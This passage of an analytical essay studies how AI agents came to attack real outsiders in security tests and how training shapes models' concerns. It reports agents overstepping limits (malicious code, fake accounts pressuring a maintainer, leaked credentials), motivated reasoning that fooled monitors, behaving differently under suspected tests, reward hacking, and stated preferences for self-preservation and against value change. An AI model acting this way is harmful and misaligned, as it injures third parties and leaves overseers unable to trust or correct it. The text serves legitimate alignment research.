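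Research on everyday norms suggests that most of these models would recognize that a resignation is confidential if asked, even though failing to infer an unstated limit looks more like ignorance. Li and colleagues found no case in which a model inferred an unstated limit and then broke it. But they had to judge from what the model wrote and did, and a model that gives privacy no weight is unlikely to mention it, so it may have recognized the limit without showing it. One could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the calendar title should mention the resignation. If it said no, ignorance could not explain the failure. The same check would be worth making on an agent that attacks outsiders, where much more is at stake.

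The results of the repeated attempts don't fit a complete lack of concern very well either. DeepSeek V4 Pro was safe on every attempt in only 9.1 percent of tasks, but at least once in 51.8 percent. Some of that may be luck, since an agent can choose a bland title for no reason. It could also be that the concern affects the model's choice whenever it comes up in its reasoning, but often doesn't come up.

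Some evidence supports the third condition. On tasks where the request was acceptable, all four models were safer with files than with messages and calendars. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 96.4 percent of the file tasks and 65.6 percent of the communication tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 60.7 and 26.2 percent. We would expect this if developers had often trained agents on tasks where deleting the wrong file counted as a failure, and rarely on tasks where a calendar title could hurt someone. But Li and colleagues did not study how the models were trained, and the communication tasks may have been harder.

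Instructions can make up for some of what training misses. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a smaller experiment in which a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, while the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Such a policy can protect things that nobody thought to list, if the person who confirms each change notices what is at risk. The reduction doesn't show that the models care about those things. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks that put files at risk and another on tasks that put confidences at risk, then give each copy the other's tasks without the policy.

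## AI agents that attacked real outsiders in security tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

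AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

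Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in the company's own tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model then used one company's leaked login details to enter its live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

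An AI that breaks into a stranger's systems to finish an exercise seems to have no concern for strangers, though it could also do this for other reasons.

### Four explanations

Suppose a model attacks whenever finishing the task is worth more to it than the harm it expects to do:

$$G > pH$$

Here *G* is the value the agent places on finishing, *H* is the weight it gives to harming a real outsider, and *p* is the probability it assigns to the target being real.

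| Explanation | In the formula | As evidence mounts that the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted concern for outsiders | *H* is zero | Attacks continue |
| Misweighted concern | *H* is too small | Attacks continue until the model is nearly certain, or even then |
| Added drive to finish | *G* is too large | The same as for a misweighted concern |
| False belief that the target is simulated | *p* is too low | Attacks stop once the evidence convinces the model |

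If *G* is 9, for example, a model with an *H* of 1,000 stops once it estimates more than a 0.9 percent chance that the target is real. With an *H* of 10, it stops only when that estimate exceeds 90 percent. With an *H* of 8, it attacks even at 100 percent, as a model with an *H* of zero would. An experiment that changes only *p* can therefore rule out a simple false belief, but it may not distinguish a small concern from a missing one.

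A drive to finish is an added concern here because AISI wanted the flag only as a measure of hacking skill, so a flag obtained by attacking a stranger was useless to it. But a strong drive alone is not enough to cause an attack, since a large enough *H* would outweigh it.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, varied *p* by replaying the worst run. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers started from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, had the model write such a summary, and replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and that the model was on the real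 internet.

The researchers ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to 16, for up to 50 turns per run. Another AI system invented the responses of the outside world, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

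After about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

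### Did Mythos 5 think it was all simulated?

When Anthropic first disclosed its own incidents in July, it said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

A false belief does not explain the replay well, because evidence that changed the model's answers should also have reduced its attacks. However, the model might have believed one thing when answering a question and another in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn in the replays with all 16 additions. As the replays went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said the maintainer was simulated, although nothing in the evidence supported this.

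Anthropic found a similar change in the incident with the malicious package. Researchers paused the record of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. If those answers reflect what it believed, it chose the plan while accepting that it might do real damage, and only later became confident that everything was simulated.

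The evidence was also clear enough for the model to recognize. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run separately, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects contain them too. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation,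 although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

Even if Mythos 5 believed what it said, it cared too little about outsiders. In one test, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent and kept going. Someone with normal concern for strangers would want to check before taking even a 5 percent risk of breaking into their systems.

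### Absent, outweighed or switched off

With all 16 additions but no order not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in every replay, so it could have had a small concern for the maintainer that didn't change the result. One of Anthropic's experiments avoids this problem. Researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs. If the model had given outsiders even modest weight, it should have held back in some of those runs.

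However, when the researchers inserted a line stating that the server was on the public internet and not a copy, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 percent of runs, it looked for a simulated server to use instead. A model with no concern for outsiders would have no obvious reason to do this, unless it thought that using a real server was less likely to lead to the flag or would break the rules.

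The excuses are also evidence against a complete omission of concern for strangers. A model that gave strangers no weight would not need to persuade itself that they did not exist. But such a model might still write excuses for someone else to read. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see.

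There is good evidence of a drive to finish assigned tasks. In the package incident, the model searched for a phone number that would let it register an account, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. In its incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond those tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model complete its tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

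A concern could also be active in some situations and not others. Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5, near the points where it took harmful actions, that it should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The instruction had not changed, so a fixed weighing of costs and benefits cannot easily explain the drop. The model's own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue.

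This effect may explain why a single line worked for Anthropic while 16 pieces of information failed for AISI. Anthropic put its line in the latest output and watched only a few turns, whereas AISI put its information in a summary and gave the model up to 50 turns to find reasons to disregard it. The experiments also used different incidents, so other differences could explain the results.

In the AISI replay, models often attacked without any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

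Most plausibly, Mythos 5 had some concern about harming outsiders, but this concern was much weaker than its drive to finish and often had no effect in the middle of a long task. The false belief helped it continue but probably did not start the attack. Nothing here shows that the concern was for the outsiders themselves, since a rule against attacking real systems or a wish to look compliant could have stopped the model in the same cases.

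### Did newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such attacks were. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons models gave when they didn't try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
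| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. When the replay started with an attack already under way, it often continued it. So a model can have a perfect record without giving much weight to outsiders, and a more capable model with the same values could behave worse.

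Anthropic's models attacked less often after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more often with each new version. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack someone it took to be real, though the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret because the newer models raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of the runs where it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and never attacks when it does. If it is suspicious in 2 percent of runs, it will attack in 58.8 percent of all runs. If it is suspicious in 98 percent, it will attack in 1.2 percent, even though it is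 still just as likely to attack when it isn't suspicious, which is the case that matters most.

Anthropic has some evidence of real progress. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. In a separate test, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Training could make a model both more careful and better at recognizing tests, so both effects could partly explain the lower rate of harmful actions.

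### What it takes to establish an omission

To show that a model gives no weight to outsiders' interests, researchers would have to make sure it still believes the target is real when it acts. They would also have to vary the harm, from a minor nuisance to a serious loss, and reduce what the model could gain by causing it.

Researchers could, for example, offer the model two equally easy ways to reach the flag, one of which damages a stranger's files. A model that gives the stranger no weight should have no reason to prefer the harmless route, but even slight concern should tip the choice, because the gain is the same either way. Each run would have to start fresh, so that the model was not already committed to an attack, and the set-up could not look like a test of its values. Researchers would also need to rule out a wish to please the grader, perhaps by changing what the model believes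 about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. Even then, a model that was indifferent to strangers in hacking exercises might still care about them in other settings.

Asking the model is much easier, but we learn less from it. Human writing contains many statements that attacking strangers is wrong, so a model can give the right answer from knowledge alone. A question also gives the model no task to finish, so it loses nothing by condemning the attack. In the formula, *G* is zero, so any positive *H* is enough to produce the right answer.

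The answers also depend on how researchers ask. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing when it had just admitted that it might do harm, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent.

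A model's stated reasons can mislead automated monitors too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It found that they would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

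## Which errors come from human text and which from reinforcement learning

Claude Mythos 5 could say that attacking a stranger's software project was wrong and then keep attacking it. It may have learned the judgment and the behaviour at different stages of training. Pretraining exposes a language model to nearly every concern that people have written about, while reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well. One hypothesis is therefore that a model learns about most human concerns from human text, and that reinforcement learning adds drives that help it score well.

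If the hypothesis is right, human-like traits should appear early in pretraining and persist through post-training, the training that follows. An interest in graders, or in finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, should grow as reinforcement learning continues. The hypothesis predicts less about omitted concerns. A model trained on text about privacy can still give privacy no weight, so training on a wide range of text prevents only the omissions that come from ignorance.

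### Characters learned from text

A pretrained model can continue letters by a saint or by a swindler, so it is odd to ask what it values. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer a way around this question. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to a chatbot is something like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing.

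*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why predicting text might teach a model about characters. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what the person will write. A model that works out who is speaking will therefore predict the next words better.

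Post-training, however, builds the Assistant by combining traits from many speakers, including their values, so the result may value things nobody intended. A care-home AI might take its bedside manner from nurses' memoirs and its purchasing habits from management handbooks. It could then respect residents' privacy when it talks to them but fail to consider it when ordering cameras.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters in OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. For evil, they had each saved copy write about a character who wants to cause harm and a harmless character in the same situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They then subtracted the model's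 average internal activity when writing about the harmless character from its average when writing about the harmful one. The difference is a direction called a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activity pushes the model towards the trait.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Evil, which is common online and easy to imitate, reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions taken from early copies of the model still worked on the finished chat model.

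Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how hard it was to push the model toward traits such as rudeness after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers made it more resistant only to rudeness. The next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, made it more resistant to evil and sycophancy. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made little difference. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

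This is good evidence that post-training suppresses traits from human text without removing them, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing. All four traits are familiar from human writing, so a new drive to please a grader would not have shown up. Also, a direction that makes a model write cruelly shows only that the model can portray cruelty. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to read from the internal activity of base models, which have had only pretraining, as from that of instruction-tuned models. That result calls for the same caution, because a model can represent a character's fear without minding it.

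In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. In one of their illustrations, the underlying model simulates the Assistant without using it to pursue goals of its own. Reinforcement learning could make that picture less accurate, because it changes the whole network. For example, OpenAI's reward for a single playful personality led the model to mention goblins in answers written without that personality.

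### What models choose when they have to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit together well enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs that would be most informative.

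They fitted these choices with a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each outcome has an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* depends on the gap between their averages, measured against their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility of *x* is one point higher than that of *y*, and each variance is one half, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

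If a model chose arbitrarily, no set of utilities would fit its choices well. The fit improved as models grew larger, and circular preferences became rarer. A preference is circular if, for example, a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. These models also tended to act on their ratings when they could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named their highest-rated option more than 60 percent of the time.

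Larger models also came closer to valuing some situations as means to an end. In 20 small scenarios, they rated a starting situation largely by how likely it was to lead to a good ending. A model may therefore assign an outcome high utility without valuing it for its own sake.

Some of the preferences were ones no developer would want. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models were more averse to having their values changed in future, but they were generally also more averse to gaining power by force.

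The figure of ten lives to one needs care, because Mazeika and colleagues inferred it from separate curves. For each good, such as lives in one country, they fitted the utility of having *N* of them as *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, and then found the quantities at which two goods were equally valuable. If both curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

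If *a* is 0.2 and the two constants differ by 0.46, to use invented figures, the exchange rate is ten to one. But if each variance is again one half, a model choosing between equal numbers of lives would favour the second country only 68 percent of the time. So an extreme exchange rate can reflect a mild preference between countries in a model that responds too little to the number of lives. Either way, the model would have given a real concern the wrong weight.

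One could object that the results depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing affects models' answers, so they averaged over both orders of the options. A model that always answers "A" then comes out as indifferent. But averaging cannot correct for a question that does not let the model answer that all lives count equally. GPT-4o may deny favouring any nationality if asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues think the forced choices reveal values that this denial conceals, but the model might instead be answering the two questions as different characters.

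A model also gives up nothing by stating a preference. Mythos 5's answers about strangers were better than its actions would suggest, and another model might act better than it answers. The study's evidence that preferences become more orderly with scale is therefore stronger than its evidence about what any particular model would do.

The models' preferences also grew more alike with scale, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data caused this. But developers also post-train their assistants towards similar standards, so the convergence does not show which stage caused it. The two reward models that disagreed about love and freedom, despite being trained on the same preference data, are better evidence of pretraining's influence.

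### Human traits that designers did not want

Most people in human writing want to stay alive, and many want money, status or revenge. An Assistant made from fragments of their personas may share some of these desires. GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing over a stranger's is an ordinary human preference.

The way GPT-4o discounts delayed rewards seems even more likely to come from human text. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply over the first months of delay and then more slowly. People tend to discount delayed rewards in the same way, and it is hard to see why a developer would have rewarded a model for doing so.

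A wish for self-preservation learned from human text is an addition to what the designers intended, but it is not an added concern relative to humans, who have the same wish. However, each person wishes for their own survival, so an AI that inherits the wish wants the AI to survive, which hardly any human values for its own sake. This makes the inherited wish more dangerous than an odd taste for goblins, because it can put the AI in conflict with humans, just as two people with exactly the same values can fight over the last place in a lifeboat.

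Reinforcement learning could also produce a wish to survive. An agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so training might reward it for staying on, and it might come to value staying on for its own sake. To find out which stage is responsible, researchers could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning in a situation where survival serves no other goal.

### Learned cheating that spreads

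Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic showed in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking in the company's training environments became misaligned more generally. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The spread of bad behaviour to settings where no score is involved does not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model only to chase scores. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that some researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. In human writing, a character who cheats in one setting is more likely to do wrong in another. Rewarding a model for cheating might therefore lead it to act like a dishonest character, including in ways that training never rewarded. Most of the resulting bad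 behaviour would then come from human text, even though reinforcement learning triggered it.

This explanation can be tested, because it implies that the meaning of the cheating matters. If the instructions say that cheating is acceptable, a model that cheats is following instructions, so the training should favour a less dishonest character. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. A reader pointed out that when Golechha and colleagues tried it, an instruction that amounted to "please hack" gave the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the rates were low on every test except one, called Frame Colleague. One of the researchers agreed that the low rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. So this follow-up doesn't confirm the explanation and is at most weak evidence against it.

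The snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model are better evidence that reinforcement learning adds a drive of its own. As that training went on, the model's choices depended more on what it believed the grader wanted. The late snapshot usually kept its promise when it thought the grader wanted honesty, which a general shift towards a dishonest character would not explain.

### How a score can wear down a concern

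With the usual penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning has a simple form. Let *p*₀ be the model's original probability of taking an action, *p* its probability after training, *r* the action's score and β the strength of the penalty. For any two actions *A* and *B*,

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\, e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose a model can either write a program honestly or cheat by altering the file that tests it. After training on human text, it chooses honesty 99 times out of 100. Reinforcement learning then gives cheating one point more reward than honesty. The table shows how often the model cheats after this second stage of training.

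| Strength of penalty (β) | Odds of cheating multiplied by | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

When two actions score the same, the exponent is zero and the model keeps its earlier preference between them. So if privacy never affects the score, training should leave the model's regard for privacy unchanged. Training should make honest behaviour rarer if honesty lowers the score. Real training doesn't follow these predictions exactly, because many behaviours share internal machinery and a change meant for one can affect others.

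The formula may help explain why Mythos 5 condemned attacks in conversation and continued them in the replay. A model gains nothing in training by telling people that strangers do not matter, but concern for strangers can keep it from scoring well on a long task with a single goal. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the details of Mythos 5's training.

The o3 snapshots give more direct evidence. Averaged over the two beliefs about what the grader wanted, the early snapshot broke its promise 32 percent of the time and the late one 48 percent. At least in this one task, honesty had become less common overall, as well as more sensitive to what the model believed the grader wanted.

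Neither the formula nor these averages can show whether a concern has disappeared or is now outweighed by something stronger. To test this, researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks where honesty lowers the score, then give each copy a choice where honesty has no disadvantage and no grader seems to be involved. A copy that still preferred honesty would have kept the concern. If the heavily trained copies had become indifferent, reinforcement learning would have produced an omission.

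Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a concern, since the exponent can either strengthen or weaken it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its models' attacks on real systems. But biased reasoning declined across its successive models, and the company hypothesizes that updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decline.

### Will the human part last?

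Carlsmith (2025) observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI misbehaviour so far has mostly served goals that people can recognize. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown to be helpful, to avoid what they took to be harm, or to finish a task. Some have slipped into a different human-like persona, and some may have had a drive for power or survival. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

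He also complains that people who worry about alignment often count strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

Later events mostly fit Carlsmith's description. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks in its 2026 incidents. But people can recognize a goal without sharing it. For example, anyone can understand an agent that wants to finish an exercise, but nobody wanted it to attack a stranger to do so. Carlsmith's observation is good evidence that models do not pursue goals foreign to human thought, but much weaker evidence that they have no added concerns. People may also be slower to notice strange goals than familiar ones.

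Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works mainly on aligning future AI that learns like a brain, thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate humans. He expects the influence of reinforcement learning to grow relative to that of imitation. He also expects competition to favour determined agents that bend rules, because they can get things done among adversaries. He worries even more that a later kind of AI will not learn by imitation at all.

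Byrnes sees a danger both in shaping an AI's desires too much and in shaping them too little. In a brain-like AI, one learning process would build up knowledge of the world while another adjusted the AI's desires to match the reward. If the second process runs too long, the desires come to fit the reward's mistakes as well. For example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to give it. If the process stops early, the desires depend on what the AI happened to encounter first, and it is unclear how they will apply to anything new.

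Over-sculpting would make an AI care about whatever the reward favours by mistake and gradually remove concerns that lower the reward. Under-sculpting could leave the AI with a learned concern for something that only correlates with the intended target. One reader objected that the terms wrongly suggest a happy medium, because an AI might have both problems at once.

Byrnes doubts that an AI would find "don't be misleading" easier to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". People react when they catch a lie, so getting caught directly affects the reward. This argument is weaker for language models, which learn what honesty means from text before reinforcement learning begins. Another reader pointed out that models like Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes does not dispute that current models work well enough, so much of the disagreement is about what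 will happen as models are trained with more reinforcement learning.

An AI might also resist having its desires reshaped. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and an AI with good values could avoid actions that would earn reward but change what it wants. The same ability would protect bad values from correction. Larger models say they dislike changes to their values, which could help or hurt depending on the values they start with.

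Paul Christiano has become more alarmed since 2022, when he thought that careful selection for friendliness might work well beyond present human abilities. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and that nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

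*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarizes the reason that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave: training gives an AI an incentive to score well rather than teaching it to help people, and AIs are learning to game the grading. His forecast also depends on how quickly AI becomes powerful, so it should not count as separate evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model's concerns.

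In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. A better grader reduces the difference between scoring well and helping, so the model learns fewer mistakes in training. That difference is harder to reduce when the AI's work is too difficult for the grader to judge.

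### Which stage makes which error more likely

Reinforcement learning is probably the main source of added concerns in current language models, and about 80 percent confidence in this seems reasonable. The best evidence is the growing influence of the grader in the o3 snapshots, though it comes from a single training run. The agents' drive to finish their tasks also supports this. Confidence should fall if researchers find that models with only pretraining have an equally strong interest in graders.

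We can be about 90 percent confident that pretraining rarely leaves a model ignorant of a concern that people write about. It can still miss tacit concerns that hardly anyone has thought to write down. Pretraining is more likely to give human concerns the wrong weight, or to pass on human selfishness, than to introduce a concern that no human has.

It is also about 90 percent likely that reinforcement learning can make a model act less often on a concern it learned from text. It is much less certain that reinforcement learning has ever removed such a concern completely. Mythos 5, at least, seems to have kept a weak concern about harming outsiders.

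## A future that lacks one human value: boredom, consciousness or contact with reality

A missing concern does little harm in an AI that only suggests rotas. But in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if a mind controlled the whole future and had every human value except one, that future could be almost worthless.

### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with no sense of boredom, which he describes as the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

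His companion essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) looks more closely at what counts as the same thing. People don't want to become bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to become bored with replaying one level of Super Mario Brothers, even if a few pixels change colour each time. Between these extremes, he says, people want a steady supply of new things to learn, and want it for its own sake.

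Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It can also feel constant novelty while nothing new happens.

The last mind has every human value except concern for conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. If advanced thought always involves consciousness, leaving this concern out would do no harm. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without being happy or sad. But chess is a narrow skill, and a mind that can do everything might be different.

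### What the essay claims

Yudkowsky writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible loss would. According to *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these few qualities. Presumably, then, a civilization without a human sense of humour could still be well worth having.

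*Value is Fragile* also makes a much broader claim, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human morals shape it reliably and in detail. This claim would cover misweighted and distorted concerns too, but the three minds are all examples of omission, so they support only the narrower claim.

Whether a future is "almost worthless" depends on the scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach a value of 1. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. On this scale, a future can be very close to zero and still contain more good than all of history so far. The mind that repeats one wonderful experience produces something good the first time,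 but it loses everything else it could have done with the galaxies it uses for repeats.

It would also have no reason to change course. An indifferent robot won't break a vase that is out of its way, but variety and consciousness don't yet exist in empty galaxies. A mind has to create them there, and Yudkowsky argues that it will do so only if something in its goals favours them.

### Multiplying instead of adding

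The argument depends on a premise about how human concerns combine. Suppose someone has twenty independent pleasures, all equally important, and loses the taste for chess. If the value of their life is the sum of these pleasures, they keep 95 percent of it. One loss can destroy nearly everything only if concerns combine more like a product:

$$U = a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_n$$

Here each factor runs from 0 to 1. If discoveries, friendships and art have value only when someone experiences them, a zero for consciousness makes the whole product zero.

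Moorhouse and MacAskill use this model to explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. The table compares the product of five factors with their average, which is a sum with equal weights.

| Five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors has the same average as one that scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. If the scores are multiplied instead, the second future has a value of zero. The first also loses about two thirds of its value, because moderate shortfalls compound across the five factors.

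To see how rare good futures might be, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each of the five factors at random between 0 and 1 and multiply them. The product averages about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and fewer than one in a thousand score above 0.5.

This toy model's result depends heavily on its assumption that the factors are independent. An AI that learned one human value well would probably learn others well too. If all five factors always had the same score, about one future in eight would exceed 0.5.

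Their example from ordinary life is also less extreme than a true product. Someone may have good health, close friends and plenty of money but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such a person's life might be closer in wellbeing to a typical life than to the best lives. One problem causes a large loss, but few people would say that nothing good remains.

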